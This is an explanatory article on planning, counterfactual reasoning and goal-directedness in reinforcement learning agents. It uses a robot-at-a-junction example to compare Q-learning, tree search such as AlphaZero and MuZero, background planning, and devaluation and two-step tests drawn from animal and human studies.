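# Planning, counterfactual reasoning and goal-directedness as marks of an agent in reinforcement learning

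## What is an agent in reinforcement learning, and what is a reactive policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In this field, an "agent" is whatever selects the actions. Both a chess program that searches thousands of continuations and a fixed rule that switches on a heater below 18 degrees are agents in this sense. Some researchers consider this definition too broad and reserve the word for systems that do something more before they act.

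Planning, one proposed mark of an agent, means choosing actions by first considering what would follow from them. Counterfactual reasoning, strictly, means working out what would have happened in a particular case had the action been different, given what the system observed in that case. Many authors use the phrase more loosely, for any imagined future. In psychology, an action is goal-directed if it depends on knowledge of its outcome and on the outcome's current value. Formal work tends to count behaviour as goal-directed when assuming an objective predicts it well. A system can have one of these properties without the others. The usual contrast to all three is a reactive policy, a rule that picks an action from the present situation without evaluating future consequences at the moment of choice.

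### A robot at a junction

A robot stands at a junction and can turn left or right. It cannot see the building's power supply, which is on with probability 0.8 on any given visit. The prize on the left is behind a powered door, so the robot can get it only when the power is on.

| | Power on (0.8) | Power off (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Right | 5 | 10 | 6 |

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's main textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) divide the world into an agent and its environment, which interact in time steps. At step *t* the agent receives a state *S*ₜ (the robot is at the junction) and selects an action *A*ₜ (left). One step later it receives a reward *R*ₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and a new state *S*ₜ₊₁. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the possible states, actions and rewards, and a function *p*(*s*′, *r* |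 *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of reaching state *s*′ with reward *r* after taking action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

The agent's task is to maximise the expected return, the sum of rewards from now on with later ones discounted:

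*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*R*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*R*ₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step counts for 8.1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

A policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function measures how good a situation is under that policy. The state value *v*π(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* if the agent follows π throughout, and the action value *q*π(*s*, *a*) is the expected return if it first takes action *a* and follows π after that. A visit to the junction ends with the turn, so the return is a single reward, and the action values are 8 for left and 6 for right. The junction's state value is 7 under a policy that chooses left or right with equal probability, and 8 under the best policy, which always turns left.

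The robot's payoffs depend on whether the power is on, which it never sees. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes such cases. The environment still moves from state to state with fixed probabilities, but the agent receives only an observation, whose probability depends on the state. The junction looks the same with the power on or off, so the robot can have at most a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state (here 0.8 and 0.2). A robot with a meter would turn left when the power is on and right when it is off, and would collect 10 every time, which is 2 more per visit on average than the best it can do without one.

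In this simple form, we could also treat the junction as a single state and the power as randomness in the rewards, and the best policy would be the same. The difference matters when the agent has something to find out. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a similar example, a simplified T-maze in which the agent may meet cheese or a shock and can go left, go right, or take a third action that leads to a cue. Their framework, active inference, is a theory in which perception and action both reduce a bound on surprise. Papers on active inference often use "policy" for a sequence of future actions. In most of AI, such a sequence is called a plan, and a policy is the rule that maps states to actions.

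### Q-learning and the lookup

Suppose now that the robot starts without any of these numbers. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms of the field, keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every state and action, its current estimate of the return. After each action it changes the one entry that the action has just tested:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

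Here *r* is the reward received, and the maximum is the largest entry among the actions *a*′ available in the next state *s*′. Together they give a new estimate that includes one step of real experience. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the step size α sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate.

Suppose α = 0.1 and every table entry starts at zero. The maximum term is zero because the visit ends with the turn. On the first left turn the power is on, the reward is 10, and the entry for left rises to 1. A second success raises it to 1.9. On the third visit the door stays shut and the entry falls to 1.71. After some hundreds of visits it fluctuates around 8, and the entry for right around 6, provided that the robot sometimes tries the side that looks worse. In longer tasks the maximum term carries value backwards, so the entry for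 a corridor leading to the junction would rise towards the discounted value of 8. This term also makes Q-learning what the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* calls "off-policy", meaning that it learns the value of the optimal policy, whereas the related algorithm SARSA learns the value of the policy the agent is actually following, including its exploration.

Once the table is full, the robot compares 8 for left with 6 for right and turns left. That step makes no reference to the door or the power supply. Each number is a cached value, an estimate of how much reward follows an action, which the robot learned from past experience and looks up when it chooses. People call this lookup reactive because the robot does not work out what either turn would lead to when it chooses. The value is still a prediction about the future, but the robot made that prediction during learning.

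The two kinds of system behave differently when the world changes. Suppose an electrician cuts the power for good and sends the robot a message about it. A system that could work out consequences would turn right on its next visit and collect 10. The Q-learning robot cannot use the message unless messages are part of its state and it has learned about them before. At α = 0.1, it walks to the shut door three times, lowering its entry for left from 8 to 7.2, then 6.48, then 5.83, before the entry for right is the higher of the two.

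Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it learns to act without an explicit predictor of what actions lead to. Model-based methods have such a predictor, called a world model, which takes the current state or observation and an action and outputs the next state or observation. Q-learning remains model-free when engineers replace its table with a neural network that estimates action values, as they usually do. Choosing actions this way is still reactive unless the network has learned to compute their consequences internally, and whether it has is an empirical question.

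Memory does not settle whether a policy is reactive either, although usage varies. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) uses "reactive" for memoryless policies that map the immediate observation to an action, as a thermostat does, and "stateful" for policies that act on some summary of the system's condition. A stateful policy can still be reactive in the wider sense, since it may draw on the past without comparing possible futures.

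### How much the word "agent" demands

In a footnote, Sutton and Barto say they use "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineers' terms "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal" because their terms are meaningful to a wider audience. So "agent" in this thin sense doesn't imply foresight. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment, including, for a robot, its own motors and sensors.

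The environment also includes the computation of the reward. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal, which comes from outside the agent as part of the task. This is a convenient way to set a problem, but it is not much use for distinguishing goal-directed systems from others. Every system that faces the task has the goal by stipulation, even one that always turns right.

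Russell and Norvig's AI textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives an equally thin definition of an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They note that a pocket calculator qualifies, since it displays 4 on receiving "2 + 2 =", but that viewing it as an agent hardly helps anyone understand it. They treat the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

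Other writers wanted the word to do more. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, distinguished two usages. An agent in the weak sense is a computer system with

- autonomy, meaning that it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability, meaning that it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people, in some shared language;
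- reactivity, meaning that it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes;
- pro-activeness, meaning that it takes the initiative and shows goal-directed behaviour instead of only responding.

The strong sense adds concepts that people normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers also included emotions.

The weak list requires reactivity, which here means responding promptly, and a planner can do that too. Taken literally, the list also excludes the robot at the junction, however it works internally, because the robot never communicates with anyone. In practice, later writers have dropped the communication requirement. Wilson and colleagues say that only the weak definition survived in AI, with the focus on autonomy and goal-directedness, and they regard this as a loss.

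The strong sense has its own problem, which Wooldridge and Jennings illustrate with an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. We can consistently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want current. But this description adds nothing, because we already have a simpler mechanical account. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore count something as an agent when its simplest consistent description needs beliefs and desires. This makes agency depend partly on which other descriptions are available, and it leaves open what the system does internally when it chooses.

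Russell and Norvig sort agent programs into four kinds by what each kind uses internally to choose an action. The last column shows how each kind might handle the junction.

| Kind | What the choice draws on | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | The present percept and condition–action rules | "At a junction, turn left" |
| Model-based reflex | Similar rules, plus an internal state that a model keeps up to date | "If the corridor lights were out on the way here, turn right; otherwise turn left" |
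| Goal-based | A model and a description of desirable situations | Turns right, if the goal is to come away with some prize, because right always pays something |
| Utility-based | A model and a score for each outcome | Works out 8 against 6 and turns left |

The second kind, the model-based reflex agent, is still reactive by the definition above, because it uses its model only to keep track of what its sensors miss, and then a rule fires. The name can be confusing because in reinforcement learning "model-based" usually suggests that the model helps to evaluate actions. In Russell and Norvig's order, that begins only with the goal-based agent. They call this step fundamental because the program now considers what will happen if it does such-and-such. Their example is an automated taxi, also at a junction. To reach a different destination, a reflex taxi needs new rules for turning, while a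 goal-based taxi needs only the new address.

The order ranks designs by flexibility, and a design low in the order can still perform well. Russell and Norvig give the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which cleans its square if it is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. If the score is one point per clean square per time step over 1,000 steps, no other agent can expect to do better, so this simple reflex agent is rational. Similarly, the Q-learning robot makes the same turn as the utility-based robot. It stores numbers that look like utilities, but it has no model from which to derive them. It fits the classification a bit awkwardly, as a reflex agent whose rules come from learned scores.

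Some authors reserve the word "agent" for systems at the top of this order. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) set three conditions for what agency physically requires. An agent must be able to build a world model, use it to work out what each available action would probably lead to, and dependably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus when the chance of rain is 0.8. Getting wet counts −10 and exercise +5, so walking has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and taking the bus is the rational choice if it scores higher. They aim for a notion of agency that matches everyday human deliberation, and do not claim it is the only correct one.

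Adlam and colleagues also consider whether a large enough lookup table could replace deliberation, and answer that no realistic agent in a complex environment could store one. By Russell and Norvig's figures, a table for chess alone would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, and the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Adlam and colleagues conclude that a workable rule has to encode how the value of each action changes with circumstances. This seems right, but a trained value network also does this, without predicting next states, so showing that an agent needs a world model takes further argument. Whether a purely reactive system can be an agent is a separate dispute.

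Miehling and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. Their "functional agency" requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A thermostat does not qualify because its thresholds are fixed. They grade the second requirement on a three-level scale from the study of causation: a system may represent only correlations between actions and outcomes, the effects of taking an action, or what would have happened if a past action had been different. The utility-based robot needs only the middle level to calculate its 8 and 6. It would need the highest level to work out what a right turn would have yielded on the same visit when the left-hand door stayed shut. None of Russell and Norvig's four kinds of agent requires that level.

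## How does an agent plan by simulating the future?

Before it turns, the utility-based robot at the junction uses its world model to calculate a utility of 8 for left and 6 for right. This is one-step lookahead, the simplest form of planning. Using a model like this to choose the next action is called decision-time planning. In background planning, a system uses the model to improve a stored policy or stored values, which it acts from later. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), decision-time planning allows behaviour to adapt quickly to unexpected situations if the model is accurate.

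### A changed prize

Suppose someone carries the robot into the left-hand room, where it finds that the prize is now worth 2 instead of 10, and then returns the robot to the junction. A planning robot that has updated its model with the new value computes 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 for turning left. Turning right is still worth 6, so the robot turns right.

The Q-learning robot still values left at 8, because it didn't get into the room by turning left. So it turns left again. With a step size of 0.1 and an average outcome of 1.6 per trip, its estimate falls to 7.36, 6.78, 6.27 and 5.80. Only the last is below 6, so the robot switches after four more trips. Real trips yield either 2 or 0, so a run of shut doors could shorten this to three. Psychologists run a similar test on animals by making a food less attractive after training.

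The planner's advantage depends on how fast its model changes. This robot could update its model by overwriting one number. If the model were a neural network that needed hundreds of examples to learn the new prize, the planner would keep computing a value close to 8 and turning left too.

### Sampling plans and replanning

The robot makes a single decision at the junction. If it had to make 20 such turns in a row, it would have 2²⁰ plans to compare, a little over a million. For a robot arm whose joints can move by any amount, the number of plans is infinite. Planners for such tasks usually sample some sequences of actions, run the world model forward under each one, and add up the predicted rewards. Each simulated run is called a rollout.

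*MA-WAM* (2026), a planning method for teams of agents, is a recent example. At every step it draws candidate action sequences from a trained policy and scores each one by its predicted total reward over a short horizon. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and repeats the process, a loop called model predictive control (MPC). Because each round of planning starts from a real observation, a wrong prediction about the fifth step does little harm if the planner corrects it before reaching that step.

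Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, describe the more elaborate version inside TD-MPC2, a system that controls simulated bodies. For each action in the sequence, the planner keeps a mean and a spread. It draws sequences from these, rolls them out, shifts the means and spreads towards the sequences that scored best, and repeats. The score of a sequence over a horizon of *h* steps is

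*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹*r*ₕ₋₁ + γʰ*Q*(*z*ₕ, *a*ₕ)

where each *r* is a predicted reward, *z*ₕ is the state the model predicts at the horizon, and *Q* is a learned action value like the ones in the Q-learning table. The last term stands for everything beyond the horizon. So the planner simulates a few steps and then reads off a cached value, and it also takes some of its candidate sequences from a policy network. Many modern planners mix simulation with stored estimates in this way, which makes them harder to separate from reactive systems than the two robots at the junction. (Another tradition treats the same problem as inference, and computes which plans are probable given a good outcome.)

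### Tree search

Many sequences begin with the same moves, and a planner that scores each sequence separately repeats that work. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) avoids the repetition by building a tree. The root is the present state, the branches are actions, and the nodes are the states they lead to. The classical algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, follow branches down the tree, choosing at each node by a formula that balances how good an action has looked against how rarely the search has tried it.
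2. Expansion: on reaching an untried action, add the state it leads to as a new node.
3. Playout: estimate the value of the new node, originally by playing random moves to the end of the game.
4. Backup: return along the path to the root, updating the average value and the visit count of every action on it.

When the simulations run out, the program typically plays the action with the most visits at the root.

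AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaces the playout with a neural network. For any position, the network outputs an estimate of the game's outcome and a probability for each move, called the prior. During selection, AlphaZero takes the action with the highest value of

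*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*a* | *s*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *n*(*s*, *a*))

Here *Q* is the average value of the simulations that went through the action, *P* is the prior, *n* is the number of times the search has taken this action from this state, *N* is the sum of those counts over all actions, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large when the network gives an action a high prior and the search has rarely taken it, and it shrinks as the search takes the action more often.

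To see how the formula works at the junction, suppose a policy network learned its priors while the left prize was worth 10, and gives left 0.9 and right 0.1. The world model already contains the new prize. With the payoffs divided by 10, left is worth 0.16 and right 0.6. Let *c* be 1.25, and let untried actions start at a value of zero. The first simulation is a tie, so the search picks left, which has the higher prior. The next twelve also go left, because the prior outweighs the poor results. By the fourteenth, the score for left has dropped to 0.4497 and the score for right has risen to 0.4507, so the search tries right and finds that it is worth 0.6. After 50 simulations, the search has gone right 34 times and left 16 times, and the robot turns right. If the search had stopped after ten simulations, the robot would have turned left, following its outdated priors.

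Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, point to this weakness of small searches and also give a more general account of what the search computes. They show that the visit proportions approximate the distribution *y* over actions that maximises

*q* · *y* − λ KL(π, *y*)

where *q* lists the simulated values, π is the prior, and KL measures how far *y* departs from the prior. The weight λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. A short search therefore returns something close to the stored policy, and a long one relies mostly on the simulated values.

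The search also trains the network. After each game, AlphaZero adjusts the network so that its value estimates move towards the actual result and its priors move towards the visit proportions, which gives the next search a better starting point. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) calls this by its standard name, expert iteration. This training made AlphaZero's search very selective. The program examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, then a world-champion engine. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games at one minute per move.

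### Searching in a learned space

AlphaZero needs a perfect simulator, because it uses the rules of the game to find out what each move leads to. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, runs a similar search without the rules. It learns three functions:

- a representation function, which turns past observations into a hidden state (a set of numbers inside the network);
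- a dynamics function, which takes a hidden state and an action and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state;
- a prediction function, which takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a probability for each action.

Each node in MuZero's search tree is a hidden state, so MuZero never has to predict what the board or screen would look like. In training, it unrolls the model for five steps along the moves it played. It then adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards match the observed ones, the predicted values match the later returns, and the action probabilities match the results of the search. This objective does not require a hidden state to resemble the real state of the environment.

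At the junction, a hidden state could leave out the colour of the walls and even the power supply. MuZero's original dynamics function is deterministic, so it can't branch into "power on" and "power off", but it can still predict an average reward of 8 for left, which is enough to choose between the routes. The search tree has no built-in rules, so it can continue past the end of a game, and the network has to learn that some moves never occur.

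MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the previous best system, which was model-free, on 42 of 57 Atari video games. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as one of the main lessons that a model can be useful without predicting pixels. This matters for definitions of agency like that of Adlam and colleagues, which requires a world model that can predict the likely results of each action. MuZero compares futures before it acts, but it may represent little about them beyond how good they are.

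### Planning in the background

The oldest well-known method of background planning is Dyna, which adds imagined experience to real experience. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) reproduce the basic loop from Sutton and Barto's textbook. The agent picks a state and an action at random, uses its model to generate a sample reward and next state, and applies the ordinary Q-learning update as if this had really happened.

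Suppose the robot uses Dyna. After seeing the changed prize, it corrects its model and uses it to rehearse turns overnight. Each imagined left turn lowers the table entry for left by the same arithmetic as a real one. About half of the imagined turns are to the left, so around eight imagined turns are enough on average. In the morning the robot finds that the entry for left is below the one for right, and it turns right without having made a real left turn since the prize changed. It now behaves the same as the planner, although at the junction it only compares two stored numbers.

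The Dreamer systems do something similar with neural networks. They learn a world model and use it to generate imagined rollouts in latent space, on which they train a policy network (the actor) and a value network. *HaM-World* (2026) points out that DreamerV3 uses its standard imagination horizon of 15 steps only in training, and that at test time it acts through its actor with no planning horizon. The actor is then a reactive policy, even though it learned from simulated futures.

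Whether this counts as planning is partly a matter of definition. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes background planning from its account of planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, applying "implicit planning" even to a chess network that proposes a move instantly. The narrower definition is more helpful here because it separates systems that can do different things. The planner, unlike the Dyna robot, can use information about the prize that arrives a second before it has to turn.

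In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) found that classical forms of decision-time planning performed worse than classical forms of background planning. Modern forms of decision-time planning performed as well as or better than their background counterparts, both when the system was still learning its task and when it transferred to a changed one.

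### The costs of looking ahead

MuZero runs 800 simulations for each search in board games and 50 in Atari, whereas a reactive policy needs one pass through a network. The extra computation may be acceptable in a game with a clock, but a moving robot loses time while it computes. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) studies an agent that can either plan or act reactively. Each action takes one unit of time, and planning *k* steps ahead takes a further α*k*. If α is 0.5, a four-step plan takes six units to compute and carry out, so it saves time only if the reactive policy would need more than six steps to get equally far.

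Labiosa and Hanna's agent learns when planning is worth the delay. Its reactive policy consists of several networks, and the agent uses their combined uncertainty as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. On motion-planning and navigation tasks, it reached its goals in less time than agents that always planned or always reacted, and it planned less as the reactive policy improved. Labiosa and Hanna made the component that decides whether to plan reactive too, without any search, so that the agent wouldn't spend time planning whether to plan.

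The other drawback is that model errors accumulate with depth, because a rollout feeds each prediction into the next. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently, a five-step rollout is entirely right 77% of the time and a twenty-step rollout only 36% of the time. *HaM-World* varied the horizon of its planner, normally six steps, without retraining the model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at six, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

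An error does harm only if it changes which plan ranks first. With the original prizes, left is better than right when the probability that the power is on exceeds two thirds. A robot that estimates this probability at 0.7 instead of the true 0.8 still turns left and loses nothing. If it estimates 0.6, it computes 6 for left and 7 for right, turns right, and loses 2 per visit on average. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) shows such reversals in a learned model. After the environment's dynamics changed, the unadapted model predicted a higher return for the plan that performed worse. Updating the dynamics predictor during deployment restored the correct order in the cases shown.

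Accurate rollouts help little if the planner can't tell which of them is good. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) proves that model errors and errors in the learned values affect planning separately, and reports that TD-MPC2 persistently overestimates values on complex locomotion tasks. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a study of models that generate actions together with images of the predicted future, a planner chose among 16 imagined futures at each of 64 decision points. Choosing at random succeeded 50.2% of the time and choosing by a learned value 51.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. An oracle with access to the outcomes would have reached 59.4%. The oracle's gain was limited because at 51 of the 64 points the candidates either all succeeded or all failed.

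### How much search contributes

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone. Adding simulations, up to about 100, improved its scores slightly. They suggested that the network had internalised the benefits of search. In Go, by contrast, MuZero kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those it had trained with.

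In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, using tree search for some purposes and not others. The tasks were three Atari-style games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and three that involved controlling a simulated body. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

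| Version | What it uses tree search for | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| One-Step | Nothing; it looks one step ahead to compute learning targets | 46.7 |
| Learn | Computing learning targets | 68.5 |
| Data | Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Both of these | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Both, and choosing actions at test time | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, where it gave the network better targets and experience to learn from. Choosing actions by search at test time added the last 9.7 points. In a separate comparison, switching search off in fully trained agents lowered scores by 7.4 points. The effect varied widely around the median, and search at test time was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. But a system that planned only in training usually scored close to one that also planned when it acted, so high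 scores on such tasks are poor evidence that a system is planning.

The searches didn't need to be deep. Even in Go and Sokoban, agents that looked only two steps ahead in training learned reasonably good policies. Very large searches at test time, with 625 simulations, lowered the median score to 4.7 points below the baseline, possibly because model errors had accumulated. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator gained only about 2 points. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the selective tree search with one that expanded every action, performance collapsed, even with the simulator. They attribute this to the value function, which tends to be wrong about actions that the policy rarely takes.

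They also trained agents on a small set of Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones. Planning with the simulator helped somewhat, but scores levelled off well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. So planning did not make up for a policy and a value function that failed to generalise. Hamrick and colleagues acknowledge that their environments were mostly deterministic and fully observable, and may not require much reasoning. Apart from the mazes, the agents were tested on the same task they had trained on. Those tests included nothing like the changed prize, where planning at the moment of choice should help most.

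Wang and colleagues later found quite different results on simulated bodies when they compared TD-MPC2's planner with its policy network acting alone. The two performed similarly when making a simple walker run, but with a humanoid and a dog, which have many more joints, the planner did well and the network performed poorly. Wang and colleagues conclude that much of TD-MPC2's performance comes from planning as it acts.

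The contrast probably arises because the two networks learn differently. MuZero trains its policy network to reproduce the results of its search, whereas TD-MPC2 trains its network to maximise a learned action value and never uses the planner's choice as a target. Wang and colleagues instead trained the network in their own system to imitate the planner, which improved both the network and the planner it guides. How much a system relies on planning when it acts therefore depends partly on how much its policy has already learned from the planner during training.

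TD-MPC2 also benefits from planning during training, as MuZero does. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a version trained without its planner by using it to estimate the value of a much stronger policy's behaviour. The estimates were far too low and almost the same for every episode, apparently because its training had never included the actions that lead to high returns.

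## Can behaviour alone show that an agent plans?

High scores are poor evidence that an agent plans. Psychologists had a similar problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may foresee the food, or it may repeat a movement that has brought food before. To find out which, they changed one fact about the animal's situation and checked whether its behaviour changed before it could learn from further attempts. Researchers have since used tests of this kind on artificial systems.

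### Devaluing the outcome

*GOALIATH*, a paper on the theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises two criteria that the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson set for a goal-directed action. The belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that did not depend on pressing. They then made some of the rats averse to the food from the lever and the rest, a control group, averse to the other food. The lever had delivered sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance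 of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats returned to the lever, those with an aversion to its food pressed less than the control group.

The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats could not learn from new pellets that pressing now led to something unpleasant, which would have lowered a cached value too. The control group had also been ill, so a general loss of appetite could not explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong. To press less, a rat had to connect the lever with that particular food and take account of the food's new value, which satisfies both criteria.

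The same animal can pass this test early in training and fail it later. Adams found that rats reduce their pressing in this test after moderate training but not after extensive training, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* uses this result to check its model. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a gentler version, in which mice fill up for 45 minutes on either the flavour of liquid food they have been working for or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

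Failing the test does not prove a lack of foresight. Balleine and colleagues review experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking sucrose. The rats later pressed a lever for sucrose less only if they had tasted it again since the illness. The other rats may have known that the lever produced sucrose but not learned that they now disliked it. A robot that plans can fail the test for the same reason if it has not observed the changed reward.

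Another psychologist, Rescorla, did find an effect without a second taste, so Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose. Illness alone reduced the second action, the one closest to the reward, but not the first. Tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action and made no difference to the second. Balleine and colleagues attribute the drop in the second action to a Pavlovian process, a learned reaction to the approach of food. If they are right, an animal can also seem to pass the test without evaluating the outcome of its action.

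### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one measurement for each change of value. The task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) repeats a similar challenge on every trial. A person first chooses between two options, A and B, which lead to two coloured screens, say green and yellow. A leads to green and B to yellow on 70% of trials, called common transitions. On the other 30%, called rare transitions, each option leads to the opposite screen. Each screen offers two further options, each with its own slowly drifting chance of paying money.

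Suppose every option has an estimated value of 0.5, and someone chooses A, lands on yellow by a rare transition, and wins. With a step size of 0.2, a simple model-free learner raises its value for A to 0.6, leaves B at 0.5, and tends to choose A again. A model-based learner raises the value of yellow to 0.6 instead. It then computes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 for A and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57 for B, so it tends to switch to B, the usual way to reach yellow. Over many trials, the strategies predict these patterns:

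| Last trial | Model-free: repeat the first choice? | Model-based: repeat the first choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | More likely | More likely |
| Common transition, no reward | Less likely | Less likely |
| Rare transition, reward | More likely | Less likely |
| Rare transition, no reward | Less likely | More likely |

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each and found a mixture of model-free and model-based choice. Reward made people more likely to repeat a choice, but the size of this effect also depended on the transition. In a model that chose by a weighted sum of model-free and model-based values, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. People differed considerably, and the interaction between reward and transition had the sign expected of a planner in 10 of the 17.

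These weights describe how well two formulas, combined, fit people's choices, but they don't show that the brain has two separate systems. Daw and colleagues also scanned their participants and found that a signal in the ventral striatum, which researchers had taken for a pure model-free prediction error, reflected both model-based and model-free values. The proportions matched those in the participants' choices. Daw and colleagues saw this as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner.

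In its original form, the task also gives people little reason to plan. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated both strategies with the best settings for each. The planner won a reward on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. Planning also takes effort, and people do less of it when another task occupies their working memory, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes. So someone whose choices look model-free may still be able to plan.

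### Passing without a rollout

Passing these tests is weak evidence of planning because simpler methods can also pass them. One is the successor representation, which *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* traces to Dayan. It splits the value of a state into two stored parts:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′)

Here *R*(*s*′) is the reward in state *s*′, and *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the expected number of future visits to *s*′ starting from *s*, with later visits discounted. The sum runs over all states *s*′. A system can learn *M* through the same kind of step-by-step correction as Q-learning, but predicting visits instead of rewards.

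Suppose the robot at the junction stores the visits it expects after each turn, with no discounting. For a left turn, it expects 0.8 visits to the left-hand prize, because the door opens 80% of the time. The prize is originally worth 10, so turning left is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. When someone shows the robot that the prize has dropped to 2, it changes one entry in *R* and computes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for left, against 6 for right. It turns right the next time it reaches the junction, so it passes the devaluation test without simulating any steps.

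Suppose the original prizes are back in place, but builders swap the far ends of the corridors, so that the left one leads to the right-hand room and the right one to the left-hand room. Someone puts the robot down halfway along each corridor and lets it see where it comes out. A planner can combine this with what it already knows about the junction, so it computes 6 for left and 8 for right, and turns right. But the successor robot has not travelled from the junction since the change, so its expected visits from there are out of date. It still computes 8 for left, turns left, and gets 2 less than the planner per visit on average.

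The stored visits also depend on the policy the robot followed while learning them. If the robot always passed a side room without entering, its expected number of visits there is close to zero, so a large prize that later appears in the room adds almost nothing to the robot's estimate of the route's value.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes how experimenters compare these changes in people. Participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then see the sequences again from the second stimulus onwards, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped. They then choose between the two starting stimuli, which they have not seen since the change. Either swap makes the other starting stimulus the better choice. Researchers have traditionally counted adaptation to both swaps as model-based, but a successor representation adapts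 only to the swapped rewards.

*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues in which people had some of the same difficulty with changed transitions and policies. This doesn't establish that people use a successor representation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and only 0.3 for transitions. A planner like that could also do worse when transitions change, because it is slow to update its model of them.

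### Habits that imitate planning

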